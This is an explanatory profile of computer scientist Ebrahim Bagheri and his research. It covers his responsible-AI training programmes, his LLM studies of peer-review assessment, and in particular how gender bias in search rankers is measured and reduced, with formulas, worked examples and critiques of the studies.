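# Ebrahim Bagheri on bias in search, responsible AI and AI-generated evidence

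## Bagheri's career and what responsible AI means in his work

Ebrahim Bagheri is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information who studies information retrieval, or how systems find the documents that answer a user's question. With students and colleagues, he has measured gender bias in search results and built methods to reduce it. Since November 2025 he has co-directed a Canadian research network on AI-generated evidence in court. He also founded a university training programme in responsible AI, a loose term for building and using AI with attention to the people it could harm.

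### Posts and funding

Bagheri finished his doctorate at the University of New Brunswick in 2009, as the University of Toronto Faculty of Information (2024) noted when it hired him. His early papers dealt with software engineering, in particular how to manage families of related software products. He later turned to search and social media. At Toronto Metropolitan University (TMU), called Ryerson University until 2022, he held a Canada Research Chair in Social Information Retrieval and an Industrial Research Chair in Social Media Analytics from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC). In an older staff profile, *Ebrahim Bagheri*, TMU reported that his research grants totalled over $11 million and that he had supervised more than 70 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows.

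Some of that money has a commercial purpose. In March 2024, he secured almost $3 million for a project with Warranty Life, a longtime research partner, on using AI to lower what consumers pay for warranties, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *AI training and long-term industry collaboration bolstered by NSERC and Mitacs grants* (2024).

He started at Toronto on 1 January 2025. The Faculty had announced him as an associate professor, but its current profile, University of Toronto Faculty of Information's *Ebrahim Bagheri*, lists him as Professor and PhD Program Director. He also co-directs the court network at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that funds research with government and private money. CIFAR (2025) named him to the role alongside Maura Grossman, of the University of Waterloo and Osgoode Hall Law School, who had been a co-investigator on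 his training programme since 2021. CIFAR calls the network a Solution Network, its term for a team from several disciplines that has to design and deploy a working tool.

### The training programme

Ryerson University's *Ryerson to lead collaborative six-year program in responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2021) gives the fullest account of that programme. NSERC provided $1.65 million through CREATE, its scheme for collaborative research training. The programme, Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI), began on 1 September 2021 and runs for six years at TMU, McGill, Waterloo, Western and the Université du Québec à Montréal. It trains graduate students from the humanities and social sciences as well as from science and engineering, and lets undergraduates join the research.

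Trainees follow one of three streams, for government, industry, or community and civil society. They take online courses on subjects such as AI law, disinformation and the future of work. Each summer and fall they also attend a multi-day institute, where they work on a specific problem with mentors from partner organisations and compete in hackathons. Every trainee must also take four two-hour classes, listed in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Responsible AI Program*, on explaining technical research to people outside the field, a less common requirement for engineers. The university's *Our People* lists collaborators including staff of IBM Canada, Thales and the federal Treasury Board Secretariat, along with the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

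Ryerson promised more than 180 "learning opportunities" over the six years, or roughly $9,000 of grant money each. That figure was a plan made before the programme started, so it doesn't count actual graduates and shows little about what trainees went on to do differently. The programme continued after Bagheri's move. In December 2025 one trainee, a researcher at McGill, won a place in a national programme on the security of smart agriculture, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *RAI trainee David Medcalfe selected nationally for NSERC CREATE SECURE-AGRO program* (2025). A newer profile, Toronto Metropolitan University's *Ebrahim Bagheri*, lists Bagheri as "Founder and former Director".

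The University of Toronto Faculty of Information describes the programme as stressing the need to "balance economic development with social good". TMU's recruiting text does not use that phrase and presents the two aims as going together. According to that text, responsible AI will help an organisation comply with privacy law and suits "those seeking a competitive advantage". The ethical choice may often be good business, as this implies, but the Faculty's phrase gives a trainee no guidance when an employer would make more money from the less responsible system.

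### What Bagheri has said himself

Bagheri's own statements about responsible AI are few and general. When the programme won its funding in 2021, he told Ryerson that he hoped to make new AI researchers "cognizant of responsible use and development of technology". He added that researchers should ask "what you should be doing with technology" and not merely what is possible.

A longer set of views comes from the podcast WealthChat, where he appeared in August 2023 with Naimul Khan, a TMU colleague who works on AI and extended reality in health care. Rossi (2024) paraphrases the two guests jointly in *Is "Artificial" Intelligence our good friend or our greatest adversary?* and quotes neither, so it's impossible to tell who made which point. They held that adopting AI is not valuable in itself, and objected to tools that prescribe a decision instead of assisting the person making it. They also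 argued that people can't meaningfully consent to a system whose workings they can't see, and that this opacity can hide social bias against the people using it.

Bagheri and Khan's boldest claim was that trying to solve social and economic problems with technology usually makes them worse. Rossi's account contains no evidence that this usually happens, and taken literally the claim would count against most applied AI research, including a tool for courts. They probably meant technology on its own, since they went on to conclude that only partnerships across disciplines can solve such problems. Bagheri's later work fits that reading, as he co-directs the court network with a law professor.

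By 2026 Bagheri sounded more positive about what AI can do. He now leads a second CREATE programme, also worth $1.65 million, which trains health researchers to use AI agents that help design experiments and generate ideas. "AI is beginning to act as a knowledgeable research collaborator," he said in the University of Toronto Faculty of Information's *Training health researchers to use AI* (2026), though he noted that most of this work had not yet reached patients. He cited Google's AI co-scientist, which independently reached unpublished findings about how bacteria transfer genes and proposed existing drugs to try against a form of leukaemia. Like the first programme, the second includes ethics training. Its eight-week course on bias detection, privacy and regulation is mandatory, according to AID4HS's *Training Program*.

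### Research on large language models

CIFAR's profile *Ebrahim Bagheri* describes retrieval-augmented generation as a central focus of his work. In this method, a system searches for relevant text and a large language model (LLM) then answers from what it found. The profile also credits him with ways to assess "fairness, bias, and reliability" in generative AI. He has recent work on reliability, but he has published little on social bias and safety in LLMs specifically, and nearly all his bias research concerns search engines. The most relevant LLM studies of 2026 are about peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication.

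Conferences have begun to use LLMs to judge the quality of reviews. These judges are useful only if they respond to what a reviewer argued, not to how smoothly the reviewer wrote. Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, including Bagheri, tested this in *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) on 674 human reviews from two large machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They took six LLM rewrites of each review, 4,044 in total, which changed the wording but kept the reviewer's judgements. They then had GPT-5-mini score the originals and rewrites on 29 published metrics, such as analytical depth and constructiveness.

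For each metric, they subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's and ran two statistical tests on the differences. The first checks whether scores shift consistently in one direction. The second checks whether the average shift is small enough to ignore, which they defined as less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences. Because testing 29 metrics raises the chance of a false positive, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 29.

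Rewriting changed the scores on 23 of the 29 metrics, and most of those scores rose. One overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, although the criticism was the same. Rewritten reviews scored lower on metrics that compare each review with a human-written one. Analytical depth, for example, fell by 1.2 on a scale of 1 to 10. All eight metrics from RottenReviews, a framework that Bagheri's own group published in 2025, were sensitive to wording.

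The count of 23 failed metrics slightly overstates the problem, because the threshold for a negligible shift depends on how noisy each metric is. One very steady metric failed over an average shift of 0.012 on a five-point scale, which no editor would notice. The six robust metrics seem less reliable than the headline result implies. When Amirshahi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, 24 of the 29 classifications stayed the same, but three of the five that changed were among the robust six. The three that remained robust under both judges all measure either how many insights a review contains or how far an author could act on them. It seems plausible that counting concrete things leaves less room for a model to be influenced by style.

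The design depends on the rewrites keeping the original meaning. Three graduate students checked 50 pairs, and in 94% of their judgements the two versions would give a paper's author equivalent feedback. A few changes of content could account for some of the smallest shifts, but they can hardly explain the large ones.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Bagheri also co-wrote, tests whether LLMs can check a reviewer's claims against the paper under review. The system splits a review into single claims, retrieves relevant passages from the paper, and has a model label each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. The study tested it on 800 claims from real reviews. The abstract reports 90.3% agreement with humans, but this figure is for the benchmark's automated labels, not the checking system's accuracy.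 Two models produced those labels by reading the discussion between authors and reviewers, and a person settled disagreements.

On the 300 claims that people labelled by hand, the best of five models working from retrieved passages got 34% right. Always answering "partially supported" would have scored 36%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they were given only the paper, while the benchmark's labels for these claims came from the discussion. On the 175 claims where the paper and the discussion supported the same label, a fairer test, the best result was 51%. A person therefore still has to do the checking, and Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues intend the system for use with a human in the loop. All contributors to both studies, including Bagheri, list an affiliation with Reviewerly, a Toronto firm that publishes the code for this work and so has a stake in automated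 review assessment.

### How a search system builds and grades a list

Both the peer-review checker and Bagheri's bias studies depend on ordinary search. The user types a query, such as "how long does a work visa take", and the system returns a ranked list, ideally with the most useful results at the top. Most experiments in this field use MS MARCO, a public collection of about 8.8 million text passages from the web and roughly a million real queries.

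Searching that many passages takes two stages. The first must be fast, and it often uses BM25, a formula that matches words. A passage gains points for each query word it contains, more for rare words ("visa") than for common ones ("take"), with an adjustment for length. BM25 might keep the 1,000 highest-scoring passages. It would probably miss one that reads "employment permits are processed within twelve weeks", which answers the question but shares no words with it.

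The second stage uses a neural ranker, a trained language model that takes the query and one passage at a time and scores how well the passage answers the query. It can learn that an employment permit and a work visa are much the same thing. It is too slow to run on 8.8 million passages, so it only reorders the passages that BM25 retrieves in the first stage and cannot recover any that BM25 missed.

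Reordering search results can affect how they portray a group of people as well as how useful they are. Bagheri co-authored *How Information Retrieval Systems Construct and Amplify Immigration Narratives* (Masud, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,142 immigration queries from MS MARCO, half of them about visas and applications. For each query, the team compared BM25's top ten passages with the top ten after a neural ranker reordered the results, and used an LLM to label how each passage portrayed immigrants. Anti-immigrant passages rose from 5.2% of the top ten under BM25 to 5.7% after reordering, while sympathetic ones fell from 1.8% to 1.5%.

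The rise is statistically significant but small, at about one more hostile passage for every twenty queries. The hostile share rose for economic queries and fell for queries about race, ethnicity or religion, although only 14 queries were in the second group. Human checkers agreed with the LLM on 71 of the 86 passages it had marked as anti-immigrant. The team tested only one lightweight ranker, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

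To evaluate a list of search results, someone has to decide which passages answer the query. These human labels are called relevance judgements. Researchers train neural rankers on them to score the labelled passages above others, then use further judgements to evaluate the finished system. If the labellers are biased, their bias can therefore enter both the ranker and the test meant to detect it. Labelling is also expensive, so researchers have started to try LLMs as labellers, the subject of *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025).

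The usual grade for MS MARCO experiments is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. For each query, find the first relevant passage and divide 1 by its rank. If the first passage that really says how long a work visa takes sits at rank 4, the query scores 1/4, or 0.25. At rank 1 it would have scored 1, and at rank 2, 0.5. MRR is the average over all N queries, where r is the rank of each query's first relevant passage:

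MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

If the answer to a second query ranked first, the system's MRR would be (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625. Changes near the top of the list affect MRR the most. A drop from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a query's score by 0.5, compared with only 0.05 for a drop from rank 4 to rank 5.

MRR depends only on the rank of the first relevant passage, while mean average precision (MAP) counts every relevant passage. At each rank that holds a relevant passage, MAP measures what share of the list so far is relevant. It averages those shares for each query, then averages the results over all queries. If the visa query has two relevant passages, at ranks 4 and 5, the shares are 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.325. Both scores depend only on where the relevant passages are, so two systems can tie on MRR and MAP even if one of them fills the remaining places with passages about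 men.

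## How gender bias in search is measured

MRR and MAP measure how well a system finds relevant passages, so measuring a lean towards men or women requires a separate score. Much of the research in this area, including Bagheri's, uses one from Johannes Kepler University in Austria. *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020) compared BM25 with six neural rankers on MS MARCO, using gender-neutral queries. Results from all seven leaned male. The neural rankers leaned further than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons across different rankers, list lengths and scoring methods. Two rankers built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had the strongest lean overall but were also the best at finding relevant passages.

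The queries have to be gender-neutral because a search for a king should return passages about a man. Three crowd workers labelled each candidate query, and the majority judged 1,765 to be neutral, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect". Rekabsaz and Schedl had picked the candidates from queries whose results leaned heavily towards one gender. That makes differences between rankers easier to see, but it also means the scores don't show how far ordinary search results lean.

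### ARaB

The Average Rank Bias (ARaB) score uses two lists of 32 words each, one female (such as "she" and "woman") and one male (such as "he" and "man"). In the simplest version, a passage scores +1 if it contains male words but no female words, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if it contains both or neither. Another version also counts how often each word appears, using logarithms so that each repeat adds less than the last.

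A plain average of these scores would ignore the order of the results, and users mostly look at the top. ARaB therefore uses running averages. At each rank x, average the scores g of all passages down to that rank, then average the results over the whole list of t passages:

A_x = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_x) / x

ARaB = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_t) / t

Suppose a search returns three passages that score +1, 0 and −1, in that order. Their plain average is 0. The running averages are 1, then (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, then (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0, so ARaB is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The list leans male because the male passage comes first. The reverse order would score −0.5. A ranker's overall ARaB is the average over all queries.

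For the top ten results, the simplest version of ARaB was 0.031 for BM25 and nearly double that, 0.057, for BERT-Base, the smaller of the two BERT rankers. Both values are small. Ignoring rank, passages with male words outnumbered passages with female words by about 0.4 per list under BM25 and 0.6 under BERT-Base, a difference of roughly one passage for every six queries.

Because ARaB can be positive or negative, opposite leans cancel out when scores are averaged over queries. A ranker that returned only passages about men for half the queries and only passages about women for the other half could score 0. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that they averaged over queries without looking at the spread. They also didn't correct for the collection, which may contain more text about men. This shouldn't affect comparisons between rankers that search the same passages, but it makes any single ranker's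 male lean hard to interpret.

### NFaiRR

*Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) introduced NFaiRR (Normalized Fairness of Retrieval Results), a measure in which male and female bias don't cancel out. It gives each passage a neutrality score between 0 and 1. A passage gets 1 if it has at most one gendered word, or equal numbers of male and female words. It gets 0 if it has more than one gendered word, all of the same gender. A passage with six female words and four male words gets 0.8.

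A passage's score counts in full at rank 1, 63% at rank 2 and 50% at rank 3. NFaiRR is the sum of these weighted scores divided by the highest total that any reordering of the candidate passages could reach. A result of 1 is the fairest possible.

The 2020 result reverses under this measure. Rekabsaz and colleagues used 215 neutral queries for which two researchers thought gender bias would be socially harmful, such as "how important is a governor?" BM25 scored 0.786 and every neural ranker scored higher, with the BERT rankers at about 0.85. Rekabsaz and colleagues attribute this to BM25's noisier results, which happen to contain more gendered text on these queries.

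The two findings can both be true. A neural ranker might return fewer gendered passages than BM25, but those passages might lean more male. That would improve NFaiRR and worsen ARaB. The queries also differed, and the BERT models in 2021 were much smaller. It seems wrong to treat "neural rankers are more biased" as a general fact about search.

A small test with human labels also found less gender bias in a neural ranker than in BM25, though it used too few queries to settle the matter. In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025) took 20 queries from each of the two sets and had crowd workers label the top passages as male, female or neutral. They then compared how much exposure each gender got, giving more weight to higher ranks. The gap between male and female exposure was 0.035 for BM25 and 0.009 for a large BERT ranker on the 2020 queries, and 0.054 and 0.040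 on the 2021 queries.

NFaiRR can also be too strict. A list that alternates between passages about men and passages about women scores 0, although a reader of the whole list would see both equally. In *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that assesses the balance of the whole list.

### Bias in the relevance judgements

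ARaB and NFaiRR measure gender bias in the results a ranker returns. *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh, Bagheri and a colleague, 2021) instead looks for bias in MS MARCO's relevance judgements, from which rankers learn. If the passages people marked as correct associate women with worry and men with power, a ranker might learn the same associations.

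Bigdeli and colleagues first had to sort the queries by gender, meaning the gender of a query's subject, not of the person typing it. Rekabsaz and Schedl, for example, label "earliest pregnancy symptoms" female and "who was the king of ancient rome" male. Bigdeli's team trained eight classifiers on those labelled queries, of which 742 were female, 1,202 male and 1,765 neutral. The best, a version of BERT, was right 85.6% of the time.

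This classifier then labelled 51,827 MS MARCO queries that had at least one relevance judgement. It marked 48,200 as neutral, 2,222 as male and 1,405 as female. To get groups of equal size, the team kept all the female queries and drew 1,405 at random from each of the other two groups.

Because 93% of the queries are neutral, a classifier with 85.6% accuracy could still put many neutral queries in the gendered groups. If it wrongly marked just 2% of the neutral queries as female, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the female group. Bigdeli and colleagues found that the passages judged relevant to female queries mostly contained female words, and likewise for male queries, so the actual share of mistakes is probably smaller. Misclassified neutral queries would also tend to hide differences between the groups rather than create them.

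The team then ran the judged passages through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), software that counts words in psychological categories such as anger or achievement. Positive emotion was about equal across the groups. The differences fit familiar stereotypes, with more words about anger, achievement and power in passages for male queries and more about anxiety and sadness in passages for female queries.

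Other results don't fit the usual stereotypes. Passages for female queries scored higher on cognitive words, such as those about insight, causation and certainty. Words about affiliation, meaning ties to other people, were more common for male queries, although the stereotype, and some of the psychology the team cites, is that women care more about relationships. Words about reward and words about avoiding risk were also more common for female queries.

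Bigdeli and colleagues used psychological research on real men and women to decide which differences were stereotypes. They treat the extra anger in the male passages as a stereotype, citing studies that found no systematic difference in how men and women experience or express anger. They treat the cognitive words the same way, since men and women have similar abilities on most cognitive tasks. They accept that research has found real differences in drives such as power, achievement and risk avoidance, and attribute these to causes such as physiology. Anxiety fits their argument less well, because a study of students that they cite found more of it among women.

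This reasoning has a gap because the two groups of queries ask about different things, and the passages follow the queries. Even if no writer or labeller is prejudiced, a page on early pregnancy will mention worry more and power less than a page on Roman kings. Comparing passages about queens with passages about kings would have been a fairer test. Bigdeli and colleagues describe the cognitive result as "superior degrees of cognitive capacity", but LIWC counts words like "because" and "think", which turn up in most text that explains something. If more of the female queries concern health, that alone might produce the difference.

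The team also reports no significance tests for its results, which appear as bar charts. With 1,405 queries in each group, the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but a reader can't tell which of the smaller ones are real.

Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that judged passages should not differ significantly by the gender of the query, whether the differences come from stereotype or physiology. They argue that unbiased judgements would keep bias out of the rankers that learn from them. However, they did not train a ranker to see whether it picked up these differences, and their demand is a value judgement that word counts cannot establish. It also seems too strong. Someone who searches for pregnancy symptoms may need a passage that discusses anxiety, and replacing it with a calmer one to match the average for male queries would make the search worse. The demand is much more convincing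 for gender-neutral queries, where the user hasn't asked about either gender.

In *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether the labellers themselves are biased. They took documents for six queries from an existing dataset, each in a male and a female version, and asked crowd workers to rate their relevance. Among the relevant documents, the version that matched the stereotype got the higher average rating for five of the six queries, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

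The largest gap was for "how to easily clean at home", where one version mentioned a housewife and the other a "houseman", a word odd enough to lower a rating by itself. Among the irrelevant documents, the only significant difference went against the stereotype. Such a small experiment could easily miss a modest bias, but it gives little reason to think that labellers' prejudice explains the 2021 results.

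### What the measures miss

Bagheri's group has also tested the measures themselves. *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures* (Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues, including Bagheri, 2022) compares ARaB and NFaiRR on the 1,765 neutral queries. The team ran the queries through BM25 and used each measure to sort them into four equal groups, from most to least biased. The measures agreed fairly well on the most and least biased groups, but in the two middle groups they overlapped on only about half the queries, compared with the quarter expected by chance. A method that looks successful by one measure may therefore look less successful by the other.

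Removing words at random from the gendered lists also changed the scores noticeably. Of all the LIWC categories, male references correlated most strongly with every measure, which Klasnja and colleagues take as a sign that the measures have a male bias. That may be too harsh, because if the collection has more male words than female ones, male words will cause most of the variation in any score based on counting both.

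Bagheri and six co-authors discuss these problems at more length in the monograph *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024). They admit that the lack of validation leaves the field "uncertain about what these metrics truly measure". Researchers could check the scores against human opinion, but people bring their own biases to that task. Bagheri and his co-authors suggest showing people two lists of results for the same query and asking which is more biased, since a comparison is easier to make than a rating.

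Mousavian and colleagues compared NFaiRR's neutrality score, which is based on counts of gendered words, with crowd workers' labels for 893 MS MARCO passages. The score and the labels agreed on whether a passage was neutral 78% of the time, compared with 71% if every passage had been called neutral. One passage described a nine-year-old patient whose mother had trouble managing her son's hair. The passage is about a boy, but the score rated it perfectly neutral because it contains both male and female words.

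Another limit noted in the monograph is that nearly all this work treats gender as either male or female. The word lists have no entries for other genders, so a passage about a person who uses "they" would normally count as neutral. Rekabsaz and Schedl's category for queries about other or multiple genders contained only 41 queries, too few to train a classifier, so Bigdeli and colleagues dropped it. Seyedsalehi and colleagues call for research beyond the two categories and warn that health searches in particular may serve transgender and non-binary people badly.

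Most of the datasets are in English, and scores that depend on pronouns won't transfer to languages without gendered pronouns. Annotated collections are small, and studies rarely consider how gender combines with race or class. The monograph still describes the LIWC differences in the 2021 study as stereotypical bias, without discussing the possible effect of topic.

### Documents that differ only in gender

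*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, August 2026) uses 118 gender-neutral queries, each with a relevant and an irrelevant document in three versions. For a query about nursing careers, the relevant document explains why nursing is a great choice for women, for men or for "you". The versions are otherwise identical, so topic can't explain a difference in score. The method compares the scores a model gives to each version, so it doesn't require counting gendered words.

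They tested five dense retrieval models. These models turn the query and each document separately into lists of numbers and score how well the two match, so they can search a whole collection by meaning instead of only reordering BM25's results. Many documents got nearly the same score in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the male version above the female one.

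Neutral documents have an advantage partly because of word matching. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", only the neutral document repeats the word "partner". Word matching doesn't explain the gap between the male and female versions, so that gap is the better evidence of gender bias.

To find where the gaps arise, Chen and colleagues ran a model on two versions of a document, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how much the score changed. The difference was already present in the embeddings, the numbers the model first uses to represent each word. It then passed through a few attention heads (components that combine information from different words), mostly in the model's last layers. The same heads help match query words to document words, so switching them off to remove the gender signal could also make the search worse. The team could make a model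 favour either gender by adjusting the heads' values, but they warn that this might also disrupt the matching.

These documents were written for a test, and a gap in scores changes a ranking only if a competing document's score falls within it. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often that happens in a real collection. They also traced the gender signal through trained models but did not establish where the models had learned it. It could come from biased relevance judgements, as Bigdeli and colleagues feared, or from the much larger body of general text that such models train on first.

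## How search is made less biased, and what that costs

Nobody has yet established where rankers' gender bias comes from, so researchers have tried to reduce it at several points. Between 2021 and 2023, Bagheri's group published four methods, one that changes the query and three that change how a neural ranker trains. Amin Bigdeli led three of the four and developed them in his master's thesis, *Exploration and Mitigation of Stereotypical Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Systems* (2022). Shirin Seyedsalehi, a doctoral student of Bagheri's, led the fourth.

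The group wanted to show that search can be made less biased without making it worse. A ranker trained only for relevance should score best on measures of relevance, so adding another training goal will probably lower its scores. But gender has little to do with whether a passage answers a neutral query, so a ranker might do just as well if it ignores gender.

### Changing the query

Search systems can add words to a query to improve the results. A common technique runs the query once, assumes that the top documents are relevant, and searches again with their most informative words added to the query. If the top documents lean towards one gender, the added words may too. For the query "symptoms of heart attack", the standard technique added "women".

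Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Orthogonality of Bias and Utility in Ad hoc Retrieval*, changed which documents supply the extra words. They rescored the results of the first search:

new score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × bias

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much bias counts against a document. Suppose document A has relevance 0.9 and bias 0.6, while document B has relevance 0.8 and bias 0.1. At λ = 0.1, A scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.75 and B scores 0.71, so A ranks higher. At λ = 0.3, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.53, so B ranks higher. The system then takes ten words from the ten documents with the best new scores.

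The team tested this with BM25 on 700 queries across four older test collections, Robust04, Gov2, ClueWeb09 and ClueWeb12. MAP did not change significantly at any λ. At λ = 0.5, the lean towards one gender, as measured by ARaB, was 29% to 54% lower than with ordinary expansion. One of the paper's charts shows a 122% reduction for Gov2 because it divides the drop by the new value instead of the old one. ARaB on Gov2 fell from 0.39 to 0.18, a drop equal to 54% of the old value or around 120% of the new one.

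Some of the Gov2 improvement only undoes harm from the expansion itself, since BM25 without any added words scored 0.33. Ordinary expansion added only 16 gendered words across all 150 Gov2 queries, yet bias fell for more than 60% of the queries. Dropping words like "she" therefore can't account for most of these reductions, so other words must have steered the search away from gendered documents.

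Bigdeli and colleagues used every query in these collections, not only gender-neutral ones, and their heart attack example shows why that matters. In her doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems*, Seyedsalehi (2025) points out that women often have different symptoms of heart disease from men. Some users will need a page about those differences, but dropping it from the results improves the ARaB score.

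### Changing the training examples

The query method suits word-matching systems such as BM25. The group's next method changed the training data for neural rankers. For each training query, a neural ranker learns by contrasting a passage that people judged relevant with some negative samples, which are passages that serve as wrong answers. Developers often draw these at random from BM25's results.

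*A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses gendered passages as negative samples, the wrong answers a ranker is trained on. Each query gets 20 negative samples from BM25's top 1,000 passages. Twelve are the most gendered passages in that list and eight are random. This is meant to teach the ranker to associate heavily gendered text with wrong answers. The random samples are still needed because a ranker that saw only gendered wrong answers might learn to avoid gender and neglect relevance.

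The 60% share of gendered samples was the highest they tried that did not significantly lower MRR on MS MARCO's standard test queries. At that share, MRR fell by 2.8% for a ranker built on BERT and by 3.4% for one built on DistilRoBERTa, a similar language model. It rose by 0.6% for a ranker built on a third model, ELECTRA.

MRR fell more on the 1,765 neutral queries, by 6.5% to 7.6% across the three rankers. NFaiRR, which measures how neutral the results are, rose by about 12%, and the version of ARaB that counts repeated words fell by about a quarter. The results table gives percentage changes for the bias measures but not for MRR, so readers have to calculate the fall in MRR themselves.

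The drop may be larger because Rekabsaz and Schedl chose these queries from those whose results leaned most towards one gender. The right answers to such queries are probably gendered more often than usual, and the ranker has learned to rank gendered text lower.

### Changing the loss function

A loss function measures how wrong a ranker is on a training example, and training adjusts the ranker to make the loss smaller. A common version compares the score of a relevant passage, s⁺, with that of an irrelevant one, s⁻:

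loss = max(0, m − s⁺ + s⁻)

The margin m is the minimum gap the ranker has to put between the scores of the relevant and irrelevant passages. If m is 1 and the relevant passage scores 2 while the irrelevant one scores 0.8, the gap is 1.2, so the loss is 0 and there is nothing to correct.

SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, in *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases* (2022), added the irrelevant passage's bias, b⁻, to its score:

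loss = max(0, m − s⁺ + s⁻ + b⁻)

If the irrelevant passage in the example has a bias of 0.5, the loss becomes 0.3. Training then pushes the two scores apart until the gap is 1.5 instead of 1. An irrelevant passage therefore has to score further below the relevant one if it is more gendered.

The team did not penalize relevant passages for bias because MS MARCO has only 1.06 of them per query on average. Penalizing a query's only relevant passage would leave the ranker with little to learn relevance from. Users also gain nothing from neutral results that don't answer their question. The formula the team considered for relevant passages seems mistaken. It subtracts bias from the passage's score during training, which increases the loss, so the ranker would learn to score gendered relevant passages higher.

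The change in MRR varied a lot between rankers. On the 215 queries for which bias would be socially harmful, it ranged from −7.4% for BERT-Mini, a small version of BERT, to +9.8% for the even smaller BERT-Tiny. On the 1,765 neutral queries, it ranged from −4.1% to +2.7%.

SeyedSalehi and colleagues conclude that bias fell consistently on both sets and all measures, which overstates their results. For BERT-Mini and BERT-Tiny on the larger set, ARaB in the top ten barely changed. The version that counts repeated words rose by 0.2% and 0.3%, and the simpler version fell by 3% and 1%. Some of the big reductions start from values close to zero. ELECTRA's ARaB on the smaller set went from −0.009 to 0.005, which counts as a 46% reduction even though the results went from leaning slightly female to slightly male.

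Seyedsalehi extended the method in her thesis by adding rewards for neutral passages. She also proposed training a ranker on mostly neutral passages first and gradually adding gendered ones, so that it learns relevance before the training data contains much bias. She acknowledges in the thesis that methods that change the loss "may lead to trade-offs that can degrade ranking performance".

### Changing the relevance judgements

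In a 2021 study, the group found different emotional and psychological language in the passages judged relevant to male and female queries. In *De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking* (2023), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues tried to balance these differences without asking people for new labels, which would be expensive and might introduce the labellers' own biases.

They trained a language model to write a query for any given passage and ran it on the MS MARCO collection. A classifier then labelled 298,389 of these artificial queries as female and 460,776 as male. The team scored each passage on 22 LIWC measures, such as emotion and drives, and paired each query with one from the other gender whose passage had the most similar scores. Finally, they added matched pairs to the real training data.

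With artificial data at a ratio of 25%, MRR fell by 2.5%, from 0.308 to 0.300. At 35% it fell by 5.7%, which was statistically significant, so the team settled on 25%. At that ratio, ARaB fell by about 18% on the 1,765 neutral queries and by about 35% on the smaller set of 215. The LIWC differences between results for male and female queries also shrank, by 36% for emotional words but only 7% for words about drives. With BERT-Tiny, MRR fell more than in the main result, by 9% on the larger neutral set and 7% on the smaller.

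These pairs match in tone but not in topic. A passage about pregnancy could be paired with one about a medieval king as long as both contain similar amounts of worry and power. This matching stops the added data from linking one gender with one tone, but it can't show whether the original differences were prejudice or just followed from what people had asked. Bigdeli and colleagues are more careful here than in their earlier work, calling ARaB and the LIWC scores only "proxy measures" of bias.

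### Worse results for queries about women

A ranker can also be unfair by giving worse results for queries about one gender. Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers*, compared 1,405 male and 1,405 female queries from MS MARCO. MRR was higher for male queries by 14% with a ranker built on MiniLM (another small language model), 20% with BERT-Tiny and 22% with BM25.

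The team found that male queries share more words with their relevant passages, which makes those passages easier to find. To balance the training data, they either dropped queries that had no counterpart of similar difficulty or added artificial ones. Both approaches narrowed the gap significantly, and adding queries worked better, with overall MRR about the same or slightly higher.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues conclude that the judgements systematically favour male queries. But BM25 doesn't learn from judgements and still had the largest gap, so much of the difference must lie in the test queries themselves. All five of the male examples in the paper contain a person's name, such as Tom Selleck or Michael Jordan, which is easy to match, while two of the five female ones are about pregnancy and mammograms. Better training data can help a ranker with harder questions, but equal scores may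 be too much to expect when the two groups of users are asking about different things.

### AdvBert and later work

The main alternative to these methods is AdvBert, which Rekabsaz and colleagues introduced in 2021 along with NFaiRR. A ranker represents a query and a passage as numbers before it scores them. In AdvBert, a second, smaller network learns to predict from these numbers whether the text is gendered. Training then adjusts the ranker so that those predictions fail while its relevance scores stay accurate.

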